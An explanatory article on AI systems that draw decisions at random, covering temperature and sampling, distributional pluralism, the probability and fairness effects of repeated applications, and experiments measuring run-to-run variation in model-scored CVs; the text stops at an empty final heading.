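# Resampling and repeated applications against stochastic AI decision-makers

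## What a stochastic AI decision-maker is and why one would be built

A stochastic decision-maker is a system that can give different verdicts on the same case because it draws its answer at random. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work this way. Given an application, the model computes a probability for each possible verdict and then picks one by chance. Some researchers want a model's answers to vary in a controlled way, so that it gives each answer about as often as a group of people would, although engineers often treat variation as a defect. If such a model decides on applications, anyone it refuses can apply again and hope for a different verdict.

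### How a model draws a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score (the logit), and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the only permitted answers are "accept" and "refuse", one token each. The acceptance probability p, meaning the chance that one query on a given case returns "accept", is then

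$$p = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{e^{z_a/T} + e^{z_r/T}}$$

where z_a and z_r are the logits of the two answers and T is a setting called the temperature. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which studies language models that serve as judges, reads a judge's verdict in this way with T at 1: it takes the logits of the permitted ratings and normalises them, and the model never has to write a word.

AWS's *Request and Response*, the documentation for running Claude models on Amazon's cloud, describes temperature as "the amount of randomness injected into the response", on a scale from 0 to 1 with a default of 1. By the formula, a case with p = 0.3 at temperature 1 has p of about 0.16 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the likelier token, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls greedy sampling, and p falls to zero. On a system that allows a temperature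 of 2, p rises to about 0.40. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) points out that temperature cannot change the order of the options, so p never passes 0.5. If a model leans towards "accept" where most people would refuse, no temperature setting will make it favour refusal. Some operators cannot adjust the temperature at all. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

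Many models write out their reasoning before they reach a verdict. Each token of that reasoning is also sampled, so p becomes the total probability of all the texts that end in "accept". Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) define a model's outcome distribution similarly in *Sample What You Say*. Usually nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so they estimate it by asking the model many times and counting the outcomes.

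### Matching human disagreement

Where people disagree, a model that can answer at length can describe the disagreement. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, uses the term Overton pluralism for a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It notes that this requires long responses and that short answers may need another concept. A decision on an application is a short answer, because the applicant needs a yes or a no. When the model has to choose one, any disagreement about the application either disappears or shows up in how often the model answers "accept".

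Distributional pluralism is the aim of making it show up. In the definition of Sorensen and colleagues, a model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

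with x for the question, y for the answer, g for the population that somebody has chosen, M for the model and H for the humans. The choice of g matters a good deal. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one favouring an option with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups around still matches the overall figure of 0.5 perfectly while misrepresenting everyone.

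The running example is an application, such as one for a small grant, that 30 of 100 human reviewers would accept. A distributionally pluralistic model accepts it with probability p = 0.3. If the 100 reviewers are a random sample from a larger pool, this number is an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With only ten reviewers, the standard error would be about 14.5 points.

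Splits like this do occur among professionals. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas and made them choose between two medically reasonable recommendations for each. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the panel, and the median level of disagreement corresponds to a split of about 7 to 18, with 28% in the minority. The dilemmas were selected for value conflict, so ordinary cases will divide physicians less. Chandak and colleagues then put each dilemma ten times to each of twelve models at temperature 1. Eleven of the twelve gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. A typical model gave nine or ten identical answers in 82% of the dilemmas, whereas a model that sampled its answers from a 30–70 split would do so about 15% of the time.

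Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found the same collapse in everyday advice. They wrote about 2,300 scenarios with two possible courses of action, collected ten people's preferences on each, and drew twenty answers per scenario from each of 25 models. When people split evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's answers still favored the same action. Switching models would not help much either, since the agreement rate among single answers from ten model families never fell below 83%.

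The main reason to want a stochastic decision-maker is that one model, or ten similar models, may refuse every borderline application, whereas a hundred human reviewers spread over many offices will accept some. Chandak and colleagues worry that a single unchecked model would amplify its own values across all its patients. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that human variation is a signal that current training methods average away as noise.

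These works do not propose deciding people's applications by lot. Sorensen and colleagues suggest distributional pluralism for uses such as simulating populations and piloting surveys, and they say its randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic and decline to argue that a deployed assistant should sample its advice from the population. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that matches proportions will often express a common opinion even if it is harmful. If prejudice lies behind ten of the seventy refusals in the running example, setting p = 0.3 reproduces that prejudice. No published study seems to have followed applicants who query an AI that its builders randomized on purpose, so evidence about how such a system would perform has to come from related cases.

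### How one could be built

If an operator tells a model to accept 30 times in 100, it will probably accept at a different rate. Arabi and colleagues asked a small model to flip a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, and the model put probability 0.678 on heads. It could generally identify the distribution in a prompt, but it did not sample from it. Larger models without extra training did no better in their tests, and the best fix that involved no training removed only 19% of the error. A new training signal worked much better. The model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer is rewarded if its outcome appeared less often among the other answers than the target says it should, and penalized if it appeared more often. After this training, the coin landed heads with probability 0.041, which is much closer to the target but still eight times as high.

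Other work of 2026 starts from human data. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter model on the answer shares in American opinion surveys. This cut its average Wasserstein distance from the human distribution (roughly, how much probability has to move and how far) to 0.13 on unseen questions, compared with 0.22 across the dataset for the untrained model. Similar training on answers from a game show reduced some of the model's creative ability. *Human-Residual Steering* changes the model's internal state partway through the computation and leaves its weights alone. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses no observed opinion shares. It has one model generate personas and their perspectives, estimates the human distribution from these, and comes 8 to 26% closer to it than an earlier method that also worked without observed shares.

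Another option is to have the model estimate the probability of acceptance and leave the draw to an ordinary random-number generator. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a distribution of opinion more accurately than they sample from it, and noted that one could feed the description into an external random sampler. For example, if the model read an application and estimated that 30% of reviewers would accept it, the generator would accept it with 30% probability. The estimate may still be wrong, but the draw will follow it. This setup also lets the operator decide when a draw happens, which matters more than how the system arrives at p.

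### Three designs for the same application

Suppose 1,000 applications arrive, each of which 30 of 100 reviewers would accept.

The simplest design always gives the majority verdict. It refuses all 1,000, as a model with p = 0.3 does at temperature 0. Asking again gives the same answer, and the results do not reflect the minority of reviewers who would have said yes.

A second design draws a new verdict at each query, independent of all earlier verdicts on the same case. In the first round it accepts about 300 applications, as the human reviewers would have. But each of the roughly 700 people it refuses can query it again with the same 0.3 chance of acceptance, so the probability of being accepted at least once grows with every attempt. The system matches the human acceptance rate per query, but matches it per applicant only if everyone applies just once.

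The operator can also draw once per case and keep the result. About 300 applications succeed, and a person who reapplies gets the same answer. This keeps the human proportion as long as the system can recognise a repeated case, which is easy when the file is unchanged and much harder when the applicant has rewritten a paragraph.

Because of that difficulty, it helps to distinguish resampling (asking again with the case unchanged) from resubmission (applying again with the case reworded, revised or supplemented). Resampling gives the applicant another draw at the same p, while resubmission may change p. For example, adding a missing bank statement may raise p from 0.3 to 0.6, and a sensible system should respond to that. But an applicant who only swaps two synonyms may also get a new draw, despite having offered nothing new.

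A fresh draw also differs from run-to-run variation, which is the measured difference between a model's outputs on identical inputs, some of it unintended. Thinking Machines asked one model for a short account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where sampling should play no part, and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the company rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

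Accidental variation of this kind has no target. Nobody chose the rate of 8 in 1,000, and it does not measure how many people would prefer "New York City". Sampling at temperature 1 is an intermediate case, because the operator has chosen randomness but usually not p. The physicians' dilemmas show how little the verdicts may vary even then. Applicants will not care where the variation comes from, but the source matters a lot for judging the design, because removing accidental variation does not make the system less faithful to human reviewers, while removing intended variation defeats the designer's purpose.

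### Like cases and the same case

An old principle of justice holds that officials should treat like cases alike. Computer scientists have a version called individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar probabilities of each outcome. The fresh-draw design meets this requirement on a single query. If two applicants with identical files both have p = 0.3, however, their verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Whether equal chances justify that difference is a question for the ethics of lotteries.

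The problem is worse when one person applies twice. Someone who submits the same file on Monday and Tuesday has the same 42% chance of getting two different answers, and no unnoticed difference between applicants could explain them. If the system refuses on Monday and accepts on Tuesday, any reason it gives for the refusal applied equally on Tuesday. Equal chances per query also don't give people equal chances if one applicant asks twice and another asks ten times. Drawing once per case removes the inconsistency for the individual but leaves it between two people with matching files. Always giving the majority verdict removes both, but produces the uniformity described above. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a similar tension in advice, where users value consistent answers, but a model that consistently takes one side of a divided question pushes millions of users in one direction.

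Human reviewers disagree with one another too, but that does not mean any one of them would decide the same case differently a second time, as a model with the fresh-draw design can. The physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues each answered every dilemma once, without seeing the others' answers, so the results show how much physicians differ from one another but not whether any of them would answer differently if the same patient came back. In the running example, where 30 of 100 reviewers accept, all 100 could be perfectly consistent, with 30 always accepting and 70 always refusing. A model with p = 0.3 produces a similar split by itself, over repeated draws on the same application.

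An applicant who returns to a human office after a refusal may meet a reviewer who remembers the file. The applicant can try a different reviewer only if the office has one and allows the switch, and even a panel of 100 would eventually leave no new reviewers to try. Each attempt takes staff time as well as the applicant's. A language model keeps no record of an earlier query unless engineers give it one, and it produces verdicts quickly. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a small model on a single graphics processor wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds. An answer of that length has room for a verdict and a few sentences of reasons.

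## Probability theory: what repeated draws do to the chance of acceptance

An applicant who faces fresh draws needs only one acceptance, so it is easiest to start from the chance of failing every time. If the system refuses a case with probability 1 − p on each query, and no verdict affects any other, it refuses twice running with probability (1 − p)² and n times running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other sequence of n verdicts contains at least one acceptance. The chance of at least one is therefore

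$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

In the running example, where p = 0.3, two tries give 51% and ten give 97.2%.

| p | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 91% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |

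The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. Most applicants need fewer tries. The average number up to and including the first acceptance is 1/p, which is 3.3 at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.01. At the speed Thinking Machines measured for a small model, even the 299 tries listed for p = 0.01 would take only about eight seconds.

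Human reviewers would be little harder to get past if applicants could go from one to the next. In the running example, 30 of the 100 reviewers would accept. If an applicant tried ten different reviewers picked at random, the probability that at least one would accept is 97.7%.

### What happens to screening

If better applications have a higher p, a single draw partly sorts applicants by quality, but repeated draws undo the sorting. Kannan, Niu and colleagues (2021) modelled this for college entrance tests in *Best vs. All*. Each student is either a High type or a Low type, and a noisy test puts High types above the bar with probability α and Low types with probability 1 − α. Some students can take the test only once, while others can take it up to k times and report their best result. With k attempts, a High type passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ and a Low type with probability 1 − αᵏ.

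With α = 0.7, a qualified applicant has a 70% chance of acceptance on one try and an unqualified one has 30%, a ratio of 2.3. With two tries each, their chances of at least one acceptance are 91% and 51%. With ten, they are over 99.9% and 97.2%, a ratio of about 1.03. If half of all applicants are qualified, then 70% of those accepted on a single try are qualified. After ten tries each, 50.7% of those accepted are qualified, only slightly more than the 50% that would result from accepting everyone.

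The college in this model gains one point for each High type it admits and loses one for each Low type. Suppose 40% of students are High types and only the better-off half of students can retest. By the formulas of Kannan and colleagues, the college earns 0.10 points per student if everyone takes the test once, and 0.079 if the better-off half can take it twice. If that half can take it ten times, the college loses about 0.04 points per student and would do better to reject everyone.

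A refusal followed by an acceptance can also carry less information than it seems to. With the numbers above, High and Low types are equally likely to produce that sequence (0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3). A college that sees both results is left with the 40% base rate and rejects the student. Kannan and colleagues prove that when students must report every score and can test at most twice, the only equilibrium outcome for base rates between 1 − α and one half is that the first score decides. The two results cancel exactly because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1. With acceptance probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the High type is still more likely to produce the sequence (0.24 against 0.09).

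Extra draws provide information. Someone who counted the acceptances in ten draws could tell p = 0.7 from p = 0.3 fairly reliably. That information is lost because the applicant stops at the first acceptance and the system honours it.

### When an average of 30% hides different cases

The 97.2% figure holds only if every case has p = 0.3. An operator may know only that the system accepts 30% of applications overall, which is compatible with very different behaviour on repeated tries. At one extreme, the system accepts the same 30% of cases on every try and never accepts the rest, so ten tries give the same result as one.

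The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, covers the ground between these extremes. Beta(0.3, 0.7) has an average of 0.3 but piles up near both ends: about 35% of cases have p below 0.05, and about 5% have p above 0.95. The chance that a randomly chosen case meets n refusals is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over this curve. For a general Beta(a, b) the integral reduces to a product, which *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses for repeated attempts at mathematics problems:

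$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the factors are 0.7/1, 1.7/2, 2.7/3 and so on up to 9.7/10. Their product is 0.382, so the chance of at least one acceptance in ten tries is 61.8%.

The factors also show why the figure is so much lower. The chance of acceptance is 30% on the first try, 15% on the second for those refused once, 10% on the third and 3% on the tenth. Each case's p stays the same, but cases with high p tend to be accepted early, so most of those left have a very low p.

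Repeated verdicts on the same case are correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that their covariance equals the variance of the underlying acceptance rate across cases, because that rate is all the attempts share. If rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0.5 for Beta(0.3, 0.7). An operator can check for this correlation by running a few hundred cases twice. The two verdicts will differ in 42% of cases if every case has p = 0.3, but in only 21% if the rates follow Beta(0.3, 0.7).

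With repeated tries, the chance of continued refusal shrinks exponentially for any single case, but the average over cases can shrink far more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p follows one near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, the share of cases still refused after n tries is proportional to n^(−a). Under Beta(0.3, 0.7), doubling the number of tries therefore removes only about 19% of the remaining refusals, and a 95% success rate would take about 9,100 tries, compared with nine if every case had p = 0.3. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) found that Beta curves fit the results of repeated language-model attempts on difficult tasks well, but those tasks have correct answers, so the fitted values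 are weak evidence about applications.

Verdicts from different systems can be dependent too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) simulated job applications with screening models that the vendor pymetrics had supplied to employers. Applicants had to apply to at least 25 different positions before fewer than 0.1% of them received no recommendation. If the verdicts had been independent, a p of only 0.24 per position would have been enough to reach that rate in 25 applications. A recommendation only put the application in front of a human recruiter.

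If p varies across applications, the overall success rate after several tries is lower than it would be if every application had the average p, because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator whose system gives the same answer each time on most cases, as current models tend to. It helps less with a distributionally pluralistic system, whose designers want the application in the running example to have a p of 0.3. With fresh draws, that application has the full 97.2% chance of being accepted.

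### When an applicant tries again

Let b now stand for what acceptance is worth to the applicant and c for what one try costs in fees, time and trouble. If the applicant knows p, another try is worth making whenever

$$p \times b > c$$

Earlier refusals do not appear in this condition. The applicant cannot recover what they cost, and a fresh draw has the same p as the last one. The value V of being able to keep trying until accepted can be found by noting that a refusal puts the applicant back at the start:

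$$V = -c + pb + (1-p)V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = b - \frac{c}{p}$$

This is positive exactly when pb exceeds c. For a grant worth $1,000 with p = 0.3, any try that costs less than $300 is worthwhile. At $40 a try, the applicant spends $133 on average and, with enough money to continue, almost surely gets the grant. There is no number of refusals after which it becomes sensible to stop. If a program can submit the file for five cents, even a one in 10,000 chance is worth taking, since it is worth ten cents. (All of this assumes that the grant is worth as much later as now.)

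Most applicants will not know p, so for them refusals matter as evidence about it. An applicant whose initial belief about p follows Beta(0.3, 0.7) starts with an estimate of 30%. After m refusals the estimate is 0.3/(1 + m), the same declining sequence as before. If each try costs $40 and the grant is $1,000, the seventh try has an expected return of about $43 and the eighth $37.50, so the applicant gives up after seven refusals. The applicant only needs to compare the next try's expected return with its cost, because a further refusal can only lower the estimate.

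Vigdor and Clotfelter (2003), in *Retaking the SAT*, used this kind of model, an optimal search problem, to study applicants to three selective American universities. The most common admissions policy counted only an applicant's highest SAT score, which gave applicants a strong incentive to retake the test. They found that this policy disadvantages three kinds of applicant: those for whom testing is costly, those who place a low value on admission, and those who are pessimistic about their own ability. All three appear in the grant example. The four applicants below have equally good files, each with a true p of 0.3, but none of them knows p.

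| Applicant | Value of grant | Cost per try | Initial estimate of p | Gives up after | Chance of acceptance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1,000 | $40 | 30% | 7 refusals | 91.8% |
| Higher cost | $1,000 | $80 | 30% | 3 refusals | 65.7% |
| Lower value | $500 | $40 | 30% | 3 refusals | 65.7% |
| More pessimistic (Beta(0.1, 0.9)) | $1,000 | $40 | 10% | 2 refusals | 51.0% |

The pessimist's chance of acceptance is 41 percentage points lower than the baseline applicant's, although the pessimist is no poorer. Publishing p would help, since all four applicants would then see that another try was worth making. It would also encourage everyone to keep applying until they were accepted.

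Applicants have less reason to try again if another attempt can hurt them. Vigdor notes in *college try* (The American Prospect) that most law schools averaged an applicant's scores on the LSAT, their entrance test, and that people retook it much less often than the SAT. Under the fresh-draw design, a refusal does not hurt an applicant's later chances.

### What unequal numbers of tries do

Suppose 1,000 people apply, each with a chance p = 0.3 of acceptance per try. Half can make one try and half can make ten. The system accepts about 150 of the first group and 486 of the second, so the better-resourced half gets 76% of the acceptances. The total is 636, although the designers wanted about 300.

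In relative terms, extra tries help weak applications most. Ten tries multiply the chance of success by 9.6 at p = 0.01, compared with 3.2 at p = 0.3 and 1.4 at p = 0.7. Extra tries can also put a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one. An applicant with p = 0.3 who tries four times has a 76% chance of success, which is higher than the 70% chance of an applicant with p = 0.7 who tries once. Vigdor's analogy in The American Prospect is a dart-throwing academy that requires $25 and a three-hour wait for each throw and judges applicants by their best dart. The least skilled player would rank well with enough Saturdays and money, provided the others lacked the same resources.

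Data on admissions tests suggest that applicants from richer and more educated families would make more use of extra tries. Vigdor reports that, among applicants with the same first SAT score, those who retook the test tended to have higher family incomes and more educated parents. Waiving the fee did not remove the difference, because applicants still needed free time and could lose wages. Kannan and colleagues cite figures from the organisation behind the ACT, another American entrance test, showing that 36% of students whose parents had not attended college retook it, compared with 62% of those with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree. Students who retake a test may score higher through improvement as well as luck, but resampling an unchanged application can help only through luck.

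### OR-fairness

Individual fairness has a natural extension to repeated tries. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from a metric D(u, v), a number between 0 and 1 that states how different two people u and v are for the purpose of the decision. A system is individually fair if the difference between their acceptance probabilities never exceeds D(u, v). For a person who faces several decisions, the relevant probability becomes the chance of at least one acceptance,

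$$\tilde{x}_u = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{u,i})$$

where p_{u,i} is u's chance at decision i. The set of decisions is OR-fair if

$$|\tilde{x}_u - \tilde{x}_v| \le D(u,v) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

Dwork and Ilvento mostly discuss students who apply to several colleges, but they also cover one institution repeating the same decision. They consider the measure suitable when a person mainly needs one acceptance, as with a home loan or a university place.

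One extra try can violate OR-fairness. Two applicants with identical files have D = 0, so the definition requires them to have the same chance of being accepted at least once. If p = 0.3 and one applicant tries once while the other tries twice, their chances are 30% and 51%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any metric that rates some pair of people as neither identical nor maximally different, some individually fair decisions violate OR-fairness when people face different numbers of them.

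Their second result is less obvious: OR-fairness can fail even if everybody makes the same number of tries. After two tries, the difference between two applicants is

$$(1-p_v)^2 - (1-p_u)^2 = (p_u - p_v)(2 - p_u - p_v)$$

which is larger than the original difference whenever p_u + p_v is less than 1. If a system gives one applicant a 2% chance and another 1%, a difference of one point may seem negligible. After ten tries each, their chances are 18.3% and 9.6%, a difference of 8.7 points. It keeps growing to about 25 points at 69 tries and then shrinks as both applicants approach certainty. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the difference stays above its original 40 points from the second try to the eighth, peaking at 60 points on the third.

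The problem does not arise under some conditions. Dwork and Ilvento show that if a set of decisions is OR-fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of one or more acceptances, adding another individually fair decision preserves OR-fairness, provided it also gives everyone at least an even chance. Several tries can be treated as one decision to meet this condition. For example, applicants with a 70% and a 30% chance per try have a 91% and a 51% chance after two tries. They are still 40 points apart, and further pairs of tries only bring them closer together.

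But with ten tries each, the difference between these same two applicants falls to 2.8 points, so the screening barely separates them. OR-fairness allows this because it limits how far apart the outcomes of similar people may be but sets no minimum gap for people who differ. An operator who gave everyone ten tries could pass this test with a system that accepted nearly everybody. The definition is useful for detecting the effect of unequal tries, but it needs a separate measure of accuracy.

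### Lowering the chance per try

An operator who expects repeated applications might reduce p to compensate. For an applicant who tries ten times to have a 30% chance overall, the chance per try, q, must satisfy 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.3, which gives q = 3.5%. Someone who applies only once then has a 3.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 30% under the human reviewers.

The operator could instead choose q to get the right overall acceptance rate. If half the applicants try once and half try ten times, a q of about 7.2% brings the overall rate back to 30%, but it accepts 7.2% of the first group and 53% of the second. An auditor who checked only the overall rate would find that it matched the human one.

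Neither adjustment keeps working if applicants respond to it. At q = 3.5%, someone who goes from ten tries to twenty raises their chance from 30% to 51%, and 100 tries restore the original 97.2%. The lower chance also deters the wrong applicants. A try at a $1,000 grant is now worth $35 on average, so someone who pays $40 per application will not apply even once, while someone who pays five cents still has good reason to keep applying.

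When the number of grants is fixed, repeated applications can lower the chance of success per try without anyone deciding to lower it. *Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (2015) describes this in research funding, where rejected investigators reapply in later years, increasing the number of proposals and lowering the success rate further. A simple fit to the data gave a resubmission rate of 70%. For example, if there are 1,000 new applications and 300 grants a year, and 70% of refused applicants return each year, the annual total settles at about 2,630 applications. The success rate per try falls from 30% to 11.4%, even for people who apply only once. *Retaking in High Stakes Exams Is Less More* criticises Vigdor and Clotfelter for leaving out this kind of effect on other applicants.

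When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, repeated draws can improve selection. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model firms that have only noisy estimates of an applicant's true value. If each firm makes its own independent estimate, an applicant gets a place when the highest of their estimates clears a common bar. Because the number of places is fixed, the bar rises as applicants get more estimates. With many firms, and if extreme errors are rare enough, the places go almost exactly to the best applicants. Repeated draws had the opposite effect on screening at p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, because the bar stayed fixed and one lucky verdict was always enough.

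That favourable result assumes that everyone applies to every firm. Peng and Garg prove that when some people submit more applications than others, those who submit more are more likely to get a place, and some of them displace better applicants who submitted fewer. If all firms share a single estimate, as when a system draws once per case and keeps the result, extra applications do not change the chance of getting a place. But the errors in that estimate are never averaged out, however many firms there are, so a strong applicant with an unlucky draw is refused everywhere.

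## Experiments: the same case run again, reworded or revised

The formula for repeated draws uses p, the probability that a particular case is accepted. Experiments with current models show how often p is well away from both 0 and 1, for which cases, and how much editing the case can change p. Nobody built these models to match human disagreement, so the results describe ordinary run-to-run variation.

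### Unchanged files

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 CVs seven times each with four models. The CVs came from 11 occupations, and each model compared every CV in an occupation with the same job description. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are language models. The other two, Jev and Laya, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All four answered the same questions about skills, experience and education, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a fit.

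| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Verdicts that differ from the CV's usual one | Top-five places that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Jev | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A CV's usual verdict is the one it received most often in the seven runs. The last column compares the top five candidates in each run with the five who had the highest average scores. In a typical run with Luna, about one and a half of the five places go to candidates outside the top five by average score. Between 41 and 65 people compete for each set of five places, so a candidate can lose a place because someone else got a lucky score. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute some of the changes to ties, since Luna and Sol score on a coarser scale than Jev.

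The intraclass correlation, a common summary of how well repeated scores agree, would have hidden this. It was 0.942 for Luna, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Laya gave identical results every time, making it the most consistent of the four models, but it was also the least accurate at judging CVs. On a separate set of 1,759 labelled pairs of CVs and job descriptions, it scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The figures for Luna and Jev were 65% and 63%.

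In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran a smaller check on models that judge other models' answers. Five decision models, each called repeatedly, returned the same verdict on 96 to 100% of 50 requests. This agrees with the result for Jev, but a model whose verdict never changed in 50 independent requests could still have a true rate of change of nearly 6%.

A decision based on a thick file can also vary because the system reads different parts of it each time. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, with 20 runs per task. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file unopened. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs across five tasks, so on at least one task it must have opened them all in some runs but not in others. If an application included a bank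 statement that the system opened only half the time, p would partly measure the chance that the system opened it. The applicant would then have a better reason to try again than the hope of a luckier draw, because a second query could correct an oversight.

### Why an average flip rate does not give the chance after ten tries

Putting Luna's 5.6% into the formula for repeated draws would be a mistake, because an average flip rate, like an average acceptance rate, can hide large differences between cases. If every CV had a 5.6% chance of getting the opposite of its usual verdict, each usually refused candidate would have a 44% chance of at least one acceptance in ten tries. But about 16% of the CVs could instead have a 50% chance of acceptance on each run, while the rest never change. (In seven runs at even odds, the less common verdict makes up about 34% of the results on average, so this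 also gives a flip rate of about 5.6%.) Ten tries would then get nearly all of that 16% accepted and make no difference for anyone else.

The flip rate also counts changes in both directions. Someone who has been accepted has no reason to apply again, so only changes from refusal to acceptance matter for repeated applications.

The standard deviations are more useful here. If a CV's score varies around its average m according to a normal curve with standard deviation s, the chance that one run reaches the cut-off of 50 is

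$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m-50}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this formula to candidates whose average score is too low, using each model's typical standard deviation.

| Average score | Luna, 1 try | Luna, 10 tries | Sol, 1 try | Sol, 10 tries | Jev, 1 try | Jev, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 40% | 99% | 24% | 94% | 2% | 21% |
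| 48 | 31% | 98% | 8% | 57% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 46 | 17% | 84% | 0.3% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 44 | 7% | 53% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Real scores will not follow a normal curve exactly, particularly Luna's, which move in coarse steps, and some CVs vary more than the average. Still, the table shows that retrying may help only applicants close to the cut-off. Ten tries give an even chance of reaching the cut-off at least once to an applicant who typically scores about 6 points below it with Luna, about 2 points below with Sol and less than 1 point below with Jev.

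Ul Haq and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recalculated the flip rate at every cut-off from 5 to 95. The rate was highest where many CVs scored close to the cut-off. If an application passes with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only 2% at p = 0.01. The average flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many applicants are near the cut-off. A model with a low average can still behave like the fresh-draw design for those applicants.

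At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, ten runs of one CV through Luna cost less than one cent, so the cost of computation would not deter someone from retrying many times.

### Where people disagree

In the advice scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues, models mostly repeated one answer even when people split evenly. Similarly, an applicant whom half of human reviewers would accept could have a p close to 0 or 1. The running example assumes instead that p is intermediate when a case divides reviewers.

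Asking again may not help, even when nearly everyone would say yes. In scenarios where people largely agreed, some frontier models favoured the opposite action in 15 to 20% of cases. If a model makes such an error consistently, it will refuse no matter how many times the query is repeated.

Different models tend to agree in grading as well as in advice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and three language models with human raters on criteria such as the quality of a dialogue or an essay. It measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. For whole dialogues, agreement was 0.61 among the models and 0.29 among the human raters. The models also agreed more than the raters on four other sets of material. The exception was a set of essays by English learners,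 where the raters scored 0.50 and the models 0.38. The human figures compare each rater with the average of the others, which should make the raters look more consistent than comparing individuals would.

The same models often share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. An applicant who is refused by one model and tries another therefore does not get a fully independent decision, especially if the first model was confidently wrong.

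### A model trained to consider several perspectives

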